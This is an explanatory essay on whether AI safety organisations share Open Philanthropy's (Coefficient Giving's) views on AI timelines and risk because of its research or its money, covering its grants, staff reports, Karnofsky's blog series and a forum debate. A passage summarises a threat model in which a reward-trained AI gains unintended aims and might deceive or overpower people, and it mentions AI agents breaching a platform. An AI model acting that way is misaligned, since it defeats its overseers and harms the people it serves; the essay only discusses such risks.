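# Funder-written research and shared views in AI safety: persuasion or financial pressure?

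## The funder, its research and the shared views in question

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Its organisations tend to expect very powerful AI within years or a few decades, and to take seriously the chance that it will end in catastrophe. Many of them also depend on grants from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the field's largest philanthropic funder. Between 2020 and 2023, its staff wrote some of the best-known analyses arguing for these views. The grants may explain much of the agreement among these organisations or none of it, and anyone who wants to treat that agreement as evidence has to work out which.

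### The money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), about two years after it began funding AI safety. On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion to causes including malaria, farm animals and AI (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

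The organisation took its new name as it sought more donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors' money had gone mostly to global health. The AI grants therefore probably depend on Tuna and Moskovitz even more than the overall budget does.

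The best recent count of AI safety philanthropy is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small grantmaker in the field, last updated on 1 November 2026. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million across 232 grants. The other funders with a 2025 figure gave about $157 million, so Coefficient Giving gave roughly 72 per cent of the combined total.

That percentage is less certain than it looks. The $409 million combines the funder's main AI fund ($324 million) with a second fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Without the second fund, the share drops to about two thirds. Some dollars appear twice because funders give to one another. Manifund also warns that the public grants database understates the funder's AI giving, which would make the share too low. The table covers only philanthropy, leaving out governments and the safety teams inside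 AI companies.

For 2026, Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and about $850 million from everyone else. The $1 billion is a budget for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and $250 million of the rest is a guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give. By November the foundation had still not published a list of its AI grants. Coefficient Giving's share seems to be around half. Totals cited in arguments about the funder's influence need to be broken down in the same way. For instance, adding its 2025 grants to its 2026 budget gives $1.4 billion, but most of that is a projection and part of it is not for AI.

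Not all the other funders are independent of this one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long been the vehicle of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving also gave early operating support to Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder in Manifund's 2025 column. A grantee who looks for money elsewhere can easily end up with the same donor. According to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. That may change. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock-market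 listings.

In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In July 2026 it announced $160 million for one organisation, Resolution. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, is getting more than $70 million over two years, according to Manifund. (Stan gives $36 million, which would fit one year of that.) The funder gave technical AI safety research as a whole $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

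### The research programme

Open Philanthropy did this research in-house, through a team called "Worldview Investigations", although foundations usually pay other people to do research on this scale. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined at the start of 2019, when the team was just forming, and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the team's job as investigating and writing down the key beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes, above all its beliefs about AI. An early slogan for the hypotheses under study was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

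The reports informed decisions about where the money should go. The team also wrote them for thoughtful outside readers who did not trust the funder's staff or advisers, so that those readers could follow the reasoning and either accept it or say where it went wrong. The team modeled this approach on GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets. Carlsmith admits that the team never expected most of its audience to read that closely. It hoped that the possibility of checking would keep everyone more honest. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also ran an AI Worldviews Contest with cash prizes, including one of $75,000.

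Four reports carry most of the weight. The descriptions here follow Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, and the order follows the slogan:

- *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that could automate the hardest human work, and when someone could afford it.
- *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that can automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them.
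- *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) finds it plausible that growth in the richest economies, about 2 per cent a year since 1900, could be ten times faster by 2100.
- *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023, condensing a longer report from 2021) sets out the argument that highly capable AI systems might seek power over humans.

These have several companion pieces. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the human brain. In 2021, Davidson forecast AI from the track record of other technologies, and Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays presented the whole case to a wider public.

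The funder began making AI grants in 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky publicly argued that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first big report came out in 2020. So the reports examined, and mostly supported, a view the funder was already basing grants on, and they cannot have persuaded anyone who took a grant before 2020.

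Little of the programme was left by 2026. It had depended heavily on Holden Karnofsky. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he drove much of this work, and that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do the thinking. *Holden Karnofsky Is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, published by Open Philanthropy, records that he helped run the organisation until July 2023; he left in 2024. After that, Cotra said, the leadership's appetite for such research "evaporated a little bit".

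Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left in 2025. Carlsmith went to the AI company Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Cotra now assesses loss-of-control risks at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, according to her METR staff profile, *Ajeya Cotra*. Davidson has published with Forethought, a research institute. A neighbouring team that worked on priorities among catastrophic risks also closed in mid-2025. Its former head, replying to a forum post by Ozzie Gooen, explained that the team had never found a role the grantmaking teams needed.

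In March 2026 Berger called rebuilding an AI research team "a potential priority". Berger also welcomed the fact that outside organisations now do this kind of work, and noted that the funder can support some of it. Analysis that the funder's own staff once wrote may therefore come from its grantees, which would make it harder to spot cases that raise the old worry about an author who is also a funder.

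### What people in the field agree on

A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over years. Karnofsky's 10 per cent by 2036 is one point on such a spread. A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such an estimate means little without its date and conditions. In 2022, for example, Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead to train the most powerful systems they could by the most straightforward method. Without that condition, the claim would be much more pessimistic.

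The shared views in question are that transformative AI will probably arrive within decades and quite possibly within years; that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, poses a serious risk of existential catastrophe; and that work on the problem now is worth doing. An organisation that thought safety work pointless would be unlikely to apply for money to do it, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from unanimity on the third view.

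On timing, the agreement is real but loose, and it extends well beyond the funder's circle. Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at any task they could do remotely from a computer to arrive "probably in the early 2030s". That is not an extreme position. Cotra described a conference panel in New York, made up mostly of venture capitalists and technologists, at which the moderator asked who thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten hands went up, and Cotra's was not among them. (Several panellists retreated from the definition when Cotra pressed them on it.)

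The funder's leadership did not always share the expectation either. Berger admits initially doubting that the AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought, and wrote in March 2026 that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than Berger had.

People agree that the risk from AI is high enough to act on but disagree about how high it is. Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading AI researchers give odds of catastrophe of 10 per cent, 20 per cent and "sometimes far higher". Someone who puts the odds at 10 per cent can favour careful development, while someone at 90 per cent will want development to stop. Carlsmith would support the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, yet took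 a job at a company trying to build it. Much of Carlsmith's farewell essay is a reply to safety researchers who think taking such a job is a mistake.

Worry about extinction looks much less common outside the field. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers.

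Coefficient Giving says that it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree. This is believable as a claim about particular probabilities, but it fits less well with Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for founders that opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." Manifund notes that the programme automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Applicants can therefore hold any view on timelines, but those who dismiss catastrophic risk have nothing to submit.

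### Persuasion, pressure, selection and deference

Persuasion means that a grantee holds a view because it found the reasons convincing, and would hold the view without the grant. If persuasion is the main explanation for the shared views, at least some people who read the same reports but never took the funder's money should have shifted toward those views too. Grantees should accept some of the arguments and reject others, as people do when they have weighed them. A grantee that loses its grant should still hold the same opinions.

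Pressure means that a grantee states a view, or comes to hold it, because its funding depends or seems to depend on that view. A grantmaker can create this pressure without asking for anything. If grantees merely say what they think the funder wants to hear, their anonymous answers should differ from their public ones. If the money has changed what they sincerely believe, the two sets of answers will match. A better test then is whether grantees change their views after the funder does, and whether those with other donors, or with no prospect of another grant, dissent more.

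With selection, the funder picks people who already agree with it, so nobody changes their mind, and the grantees' agreement should show up in print before their first grant. Coefficient Giving has a lot of room to select because, according to Manifund, it usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. Grantees selected this way may or may not have had good reasons for their views. But the number who agree with the funder is poor evidence for those views, because it may only reflect whom the funder prefers to fund.

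Deference, which means adopting a view out of trust in its source without checking the reasons, can overlap with the other three explanations. It is easy to mistake for persuasion. A researcher who can quote the median year from a report, but not the assumptions that produced it, has deferred to the author. If researchers are deferring, their estimates should cluster around a well-known figure and shift together when its author revises it. People without grants can defer just as readily, so agreement among unfunded researchers would be evidence against financial pressure but would not show that anyone had checked the argument. Several explanations can also apply to a single organisation. Its founders may have worried about AI long before they met the funder, taken their timeline from Cotra's report without examining it, and later hesitated to publish a contrary result.

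## The view that grantees were persuaded by argument

Grantees may have come to share the funder's views because its staff made a good case for them. The reports look like attempts to convince readers. Cotra's best guess in the biological anchors report was an 18 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, but she thought anything from about 2 to 45 per cent might be defensible, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 check on the forecasts. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky summarised her method for lay readers, explained how it could be too early or too late, and admitted that its many assumptions counted against it. Carlsmith called the risk estimate in the power-seeking report personal and unstable, and said that it was not Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

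Readers could also put their own numbers into Cotra's model. A forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, includes a sample statement from an imagined reader who does this after half an hour's thought and gets a median of 2030, twenty years earlier than Cotra's. One commenter on the 2022 check had rerun a version of her model with formal confidence intervals.

Open Philanthropy even offered money for objections. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in its AI Worldviews Contest, and their estimate was far below anything the funder's staff had published. They listed the steps that would all have to succeed before AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and estimated the probability that they all would.

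There is also some evidence, though less, that people who didn't need grants found the work useful. In The New York Times' *Transcript Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, the journalist Ezra Klein presented Karnofsky's ideas to a general audience as practical and grounded, even when they lead to very strange conclusions.

Open Philanthropy published hundreds of pages of reasons for its priorities, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted applicants to comply. But it wanted the research for its own decisions anyway, and a foundation may also publish to look rigorous to donors and recruits. Publication made it possible for grantees to be persuaded. Whether they were depends on what they did with the argument, which most people encountered in a much shorter form than the reports.

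### The "most important century" series

Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he started a personal blog, Cold Takes, in the summer of 2021. Its main work is a series of posts arguing that this could be the most important century ever for humanity, because AI could speed up science and technology enormously. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky (2021) wrote that he wanted either to get the idea more attention or to get more chances to "be criticized and change my mind". He claimed almost no originality, saying that most of the ideas came from years of discussion among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time) and from Open Philanthropy's own research team.

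The opening posts describe how strange the long-run future could be, with conscious people made of software and a civilization spread across the galaxy. The argument that this century is remarkable starts with economic growth. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. At that rate it doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy. Growth of a few per cent a year therefore has to stop at some point. It could fade into stagnation, end in a collapse, or accelerate until it hits physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would hit those limits within about 250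 years.

Many readers reacted with something like "call me in a few thousand years". In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* Karnofsky answered that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer the current growth rate has only just begun. Other readers said that people can get richer without using more material. On Cold Takes he took that idea forward another 1,200 years or so, by which time there would have to be someone, for every atom in the galaxy, whose year was 20 billion times better than a perfect year. (He allowed that this was conceivable.)

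I find nothing in either reply that would bring the end of steady growth nearer to the present. 

The arithmetic shows only that steady growth is a poor default assumption over very long periods. To argue that growth could explode this century, Karnofsky cites a curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the history of economic growth, which reaches infinity before 2100. Outside experts never reviewed that analysis, and some economic history counts against it. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1965, while its annual growth has fallen from around 6 per cent to around 3. When a reader raised this, Karnofsky agreed that it was important. He said that on economic trends alone he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent; the rest of his confidence comes from AI.

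For most of history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. That loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when people began to get richer instead of more numerous. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky argues that AI able to do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology could restore the loop. He calls such AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could be one system or many. Developers might train some AIs to write papers or design experiments, others to judge the results, and others to manage the work. If these systems could also find cheaper ways to make more of themselves, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people.

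In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky drew on nine pieces of research about when this might happen, but only three of them give probabilities by year. Two are a survey of AI researchers and Cotra's report. In the third, "semi-informative priors", Davidson asks what someone would predict if they knew only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested, and that they had not yet succeeded.

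| Forecast, as Karnofsky reports it | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra, biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson, semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Karnofsky's numbers are close to those in the first two rows and far from Davidson's. He treats Davidson's report mainly as a reason not to be surprised if transformative AI comes soon. That is a fair use of it, but someone who trusted the report more would end up with a much lower forecast. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* found that he had read his sources accurately and that his forecast was consistent with them, but also that he never says how much weight he gives each one. So a reader can change the numbers in Cotra's model but cannot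 recalculate the headline figure of Karnofsky's series.

The survey is weaker support than it looks. Karnofsky himself sees signs that the researchers surveyed were not thinking very hard, and differently worded questions produced much later dates. Six of the nine pieces came from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, and he disclosed both facts directly below his table.

The danger arises because developers train these systems by rewarding results and know little about what goes on inside them. Karnofsky imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever it advances technology or makes money. Doing either often gives it control of more electricity, so it comes to want electricity for its own sake, and nobody notices this until the AI is powerful. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though many care more about status or enjoyment. An AI with unintended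 aims might deceive people or defeat them outright. The post gives no probability for any of this and refers readers to other sources, including Carlsmith's report, for the full argument.

Karnofsky ends with a mild request, a "Call to Vigilance." He asks convinced readers to take whatever steps look good under most assumptions and otherwise get into a better position to act later, rather than rush into doing something and then move on. He does not tell them to adopt his grant priorities.

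### Readers and objections

Karnofsky wrote for people without a technical background and offered the series as blog posts, audio, a PDF and an e-book. People close to him test-read it, including Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving; Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell; and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Most of what is known about the series' influence is anecdotal. Klein's interview brought it to an audience well beyond the field. People in the field began to recommend it to newcomers as an introduction to AI risk, and new research scholars at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute read drafts for a group discussion. One of them was surprised by how readily the others accepted such an unusual view on such informal arguments. The series was still the subject of a podcast episode in August 2025, *The most important century (with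 Holden Karnofsky)*. None of this shows how many grantees read it or changed their minds, and those who already shared its conclusions in 2021 must have got them from somewhere else.

Karnofsky made one of the best objections himself. In October 2021 he published *Weak point in "most important century"*, about what happens if AI can automate only 99 per cent of scientific work. It might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or have to wait for a regulator after running them. The remaining 1 per cent could delay the rest, and growth might be far less dramatic. He accepted nearly all of this, but replied that automating a few activities might be enough. If AI could make better computers, solar panels, robots and space probes without human help, energy and computing power could still grow explosively. He admitted that he had not thoroughly demonstrated this. That is a large gap, because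 the comparison with earlier bursts of growth depends on removing the human bottleneck altogether.

A second post on weak points is about "lock-in", the idea that advanced AI could produce societies that stay the same for billions of years. Karnofsky called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supports it. Without lock-in, AI could still transform this century, but it is harder to see why this century would matter more than all later ones.

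Critics also complained that Karnofsky never defined "most important" precisely enough to compare two centuries. Elsewhere in the series he puts the chance that the title is true, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 per cent. When a reader suggested that he simply say AI will be extremely important, he replied that a weaker phrase would not convey how strong the claim is, and that the spirit of the series could be right even if the title turned out to be wrong. That is a reasonable defence of a headline, but it also makes the series hard to refute, because a critic who disproves the title has not addressed what Karnofsky says he cares about.

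Karnofsky spent the most time on the objection that the discussion is too small, homogeneous and insular to trust, and that it would be better to wait for a proper field of experts, like the one for climate change. He agreed with the description but argued that there may be no time to wait, and that someone who always insists on expert consensus will never be early to anything important. He also described spending years looking for fatal flaws in the hypothesis. He and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute it, so they produced the reports and commissioned outside reviews. By the end, he believed the hypothesis more strongly than before.

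### Conviction and deference

Karnofsky is therefore the best-documented case of someone persuaded by Open Philanthropy's research, and he had a team working for him on the question for years. He admits that the early arguments came mostly or entirely from other people, and that he and his colleagues often relied on their impressions of what well-informed people thought. They deferred to others at first and later did the checking themselves, which few grantees had the resources to do.

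Suppose the head of a training programme for safety researchers says that transformative AI is as likely as not to arrive by 2060. If Karnofsky's series convinced them, they should be able to explain how its argument reaches that date. They would know that the history of economic growth makes a century of dramatic change more plausible but does not establish the date, and they could explain why they trust Cotra's forecast more than Davidson's.

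They should also be able to name the premise they trust least. Full automation is a good answer, but Karnofsky published it, so a grantee could have picked it up along with the conclusion. A weakness he did not list would be better evidence of independent thought. So would a partial disagreement, such as accepting the forecast but thinking developers will probably notice and fix an AI's unwanted aims.

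Grantees can also be asked what would change their minds. Someone persuaded by argument can name evidence in advance, such as several years in which AI does nearly all research tasks and science still does not speed up. If their answer is a change in Cotra's median forecast, they are deferring to her.

Deference can still be reasonable. Someone who teaches programming to safety researchers has no particular reason to work out how much computation a human brain performs. Karnofsky's *First Post* (2021) lists among the blog's themes how to decide what to believe without time to study the evidence. Deference becomes a problem when people repeat a borrowed number as if it were their own. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests saying outright whose number it is. One of its example speakers adopts Cotra's timelines because nobody else seems to have given the question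 as much thought.

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to on AI timelines. The two most common answers were themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Karnofsky was in the next group. The sample was small and self-selected, the respondents may not have had grants, and people like to say that they think for themselves. The two answers also overlap, because someone who spent half an hour with Cotra's model could have given either. One forum user admitted that hearing Cotra's dates had strongly influenced even views that felt independent. Still, the answers fit neither a simple account of persuasion nor one in which everybody copies the funder, since many people had at least tried to form their own view and many relied on Cotra, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff.

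### Arguing with a funder

Karnofsky did many things that someone arguing as an equal would do. He answered critics in the comments and corrected a mislabelled survey term when a reader pointed it out. At the 2022 team's request, he added a footnote about missing reviews. The single-document version of the series includes both posts on its weak points as appendices. According to the blog's *About* page, all opinions on the blog are his own.

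Karnofsky also helped decide where the money went, and he said Open Philanthropy produced the timelines research to inform its grants. A grantee could therefore hardly treat his blog as a private hobby, whatever its *About* page said. His position gave the argument extra weight even with outsiders. Klein told listeners that Karnofsky and his team had to take such questions seriously because they were giving away money. That is a reason to pay attention to Karnofsky, but it has no bearing on whether AI can automate science.

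The two sides also had unequal resources. Karnofsky could draw on several years of staff research and pay experts to review it. A critic usually worked in spare evenings and first had to work out exactly what the claim was. The contest partly offset this by paying for objections, but the funder still chose the question and the winners.

Karnofsky hoped that if the hypothesis became better known and more influential, someone would find the flaw in it. In *AI Timelines* he suggests that nobody had yet done so because the real experts may have found the idea too silly to bother with, or because the people who could refute it may not yet have become experts. He does not mention that some of the best-informed readers worked for organisations he funded and might have preferred not to contradict him. Those readers could have stayed silent because they agreed, lacked time or were being cautious,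 and Karnofsky could not tell which.

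## The view that grantees agree because of the money

People whose salaries come from a grant have an obvious reason not to contradict the grantmaker. This can produce agreement without any grantee lying. Imagine a small research organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder. Its director has read the funder's reports and knows roughly when its staff expect transformative AI and how dangerous they think it is. In the next application, the director puts first the projects that make most sense on those assumptions, and leaves out a colleague's memo arguing that the assumptions are wrong. The grant comes through and the organisation hires people who want to do that work. After two years of telling recruits and journalists why the work matters, the director believes it, and an outsider counts the organisation as one more that agrees with the funder.

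Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of AI safety philanthropy in 2025. When one funder provides that much of a field's money, many directors face the same choice at the same time, and what look like dozens of separate judgments may be closer to one. The evidence that this has happened in AI safety is mostly testimony, much of it from two forum posts and the comments arguing about them.

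### Premises that come from the funder

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) makes the most direct accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and thinks AI is far more likely to kill everyone than the funder's reports suggested. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the funder's view. They said that sort of worldview would control MIRI's chances of getting money, so MIRI should address itself to those premises. He summarises the premises as a median of 30 years or more until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and a chance of "utter ruin" below 10 per cent.

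Yudkowsky thinks the money made people too calm about AI risk, while critics outside the field usually say it made them too alarmed. In Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian calls the worry about cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction" and fears that the funder's network will distract Congress from the harms of existing systems. Both complaints could be right if the funder holds a moderate view and draws people toward it from both sides. People may also be quickest to suspect the influence of money when they reject the opinion.

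Yudkowsky's recollection gives one side of an undated conversation with unnamed staff, and he describes himself as an outsider who had largely given up on the organisation. His account is still plausible, because a helpful grantmaker might well say "most of us think roughly this, so explain why your plan works if we're right", and an applicant could hear that as a condition. But MIRI did not adopt the premises. Yudkowsky kept attacking them in public, and he has said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would have savings to fall back on and feel freer to speak his mind. Other applicants had no such savings, so his refusal to conform is weak evidence of what they did.

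Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, about a fellowship that places technology advisers in Congress and federal agencies. According to the document, the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but it also valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The Horizon Institute, which now runs the fellowship, says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and the wording no longer appears on its fellowship page. A document is better evidence than a memory, but people can be interested in a risk without thinking it is large. A criterion like this also works mainly by selecting people who already have the interest, rather than by changing their views.

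### What the grants were aimed at

Yudkowsky asked people to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, either someone with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial money or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Inviting dissenters to give talks did not count. He later explained that he chose this cut-off because ChatGPT changed which opinions earned "contemptuous looks". He suspects that Open Philanthropy had settled on whichever views would get the best mix of looks from the people it cared about. If so, its staff were under social pressure themselves and passed it on to grantees along with the money.

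Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave the fullest answer among the LessWrong replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. His sense was that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risk above 10 per cent. He said that many staff held such views themselves, and that many also thought a grant could do more good if AI came soon and was hard to control, so they concentrated on that case even if they thought it less likely. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would not have been such a high priority without the 10 per cent forecast for 2036. He admitted that he had offered no comparable evidence about risk estimates.

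Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, backed this up. He had spent significant time considering what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He had thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and some wanted the funder to maximise the amount of money it gave away.

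These replies separate how likely a scenario is from how much a grant can achieve in it. Suppose a funder gives fast AI only a 20 per cent chance but thinks a grant would do five times as much good in that case as in the slow one. More than half of the grant's expected good then comes from the fast case. An applicant who expects AGI in eight years and another who expects it in forty could propose the same project, and neither would gain much by repeating Cotra's median. Both would still have to treat catastrophe as a serious possibility. So if money does influence opinion, it should have more effect on whether people think the risk is worth working on than on when they expect AGI.

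The same goes for policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, says that the funder would support work with a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turns out, whether or not the grantee was interested in transformative AI. It lists grants to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the World Economic Forum, among others. In 2023 a spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks." Organisations of that kind are usually free to disagree because they have other work and other donors, but a group that exists only because of the funder has less freedom, even under this policy.

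The replies also gave some evidence about the funder's public reputation. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10 per cent or over 90. Someone who helped build Davidson's takeoff model, which pointed to shorter timelines than Cotra's, said that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that the report was almost final well before ChatGPT, though it came out two months after. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by hedged warnings and compared the funder to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship who tells the passengers that, according to expert analysis, there is a 10 per cent chance of going down as early as next week.

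Yudkowsky had also accused effective altruists at Oxford of holding the same bad timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord replied under Yudkowsky's post with the results of an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, which received Open Philanthropy grants that year and later. Eight people each drew a curve showing when they expected AGI, without seeing anyone else's. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034, sixteen years earlier than the median Cotra published three years later. At least some people at a grantee organisation therefore held views far from the number that critics say grantees had to accept. But the exercise was private, so it doesn't show what they would have written in a grant application.

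Shlegeris's testimony has an obvious weakness, since Redwood is a large grantee. He has been rude about some of the funder's output, calling Carlsmith's paper on takeover risk silly, and has written that he never felt any pressure from its AI researchers to play down his concerns. His account is some evidence against financial pressure, but people who had felt such pressure would have more reason to keep quiet, so a forum thread will tend to collect reassuring accounts from current grantees and angry ones from people who have stopped applying.

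### Guessing what the funder wants

An applicant who gets no instructions will try to work out what the funder wants. The best-known description of this is *On deference to funders* by Rowe (2025), who has worked at charities inside and outside effective altruism. Rowe describes one organisation that made a major change of strategy because of about three sentences of written feedback, without first talking to the funder or anyone else, and a second that seemed to do much the same. Rowe has also seen projects go ahead because the funder liked them, even though everyone involved thought they were a bad idea. At most other charities Rowe has known, staff treat a foundation as a useful outsider whose opinions about their work carry little or no weight.

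Nick Laing, who runs an organisation that gets only a minority of its money from effective altruists, commented that these stories were hard to believe. Laing said that in seven years no funder had ever tried to suggest a major change of course, but did recognise a different habit, "chasing the money", in which large aid charities shift their focus to get new funding. Money changes what charities do almost everywhere, but both Rowe and Laing found it odd to treat the funder as an authority on the work.

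Nobody can check Rowe's cases, because Rowe removed the names to protect the people involved. The essay is an unfinished draft from November 2023, which Rowe spent another hour on in March 2025 and labelled "extremely low-confidence". The cases come from several causes, and much of Rowe's own experience is in animal advocacy. None of the cases mentions a timeline or a risk estimate. Changing strategy after three sentences from a funder may also be sensible, if those sentences are right or the alternative is closing down. Rowe's evidence makes it plausible that a few words from a funder can redirect an organisation, but it doesn't show that they can change what a safety researcher says about timelines or risk.

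Applicants may also guess wrongly about why the funder refused them. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in late 2024 that it turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that people could not infer the reason from a refusal alone. He said most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often the work looked good but suited another donor better, or his team was busy with something else that quarter. A grant also did not mean that the funder endorsed everything about the recipient. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk.

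This is a good answer to the charge that the funder punishes dissent. It is a weaker answer to the concern that grantees guess at what the funder wants, because a director who is refused without a reason still has a payroll to meet and will probably guess cautiously. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures, the source of most of the money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, a limit his original statement had left out. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that other donors had money for such work. The limit concerns party politics and has no direct bearing on timelines, but it means that the people who had inferred unstated limits were partly right.

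Some staff saw the danger and tried to avoid it. A researcher who replied to Yudkowsky had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, another grantee, and had once asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about a question. The staff member declined to answer, so that grantees would not overfit to the funder's beliefs. The researcher was frustrated and protested that the group was far too opinionated to adopt anyone's views without question. This account is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff spelling out the premises, unless different staff behaved differently, which is quite likely in an organisation of that size. Declining to answer cannot have helped much after Cotra's median was published.

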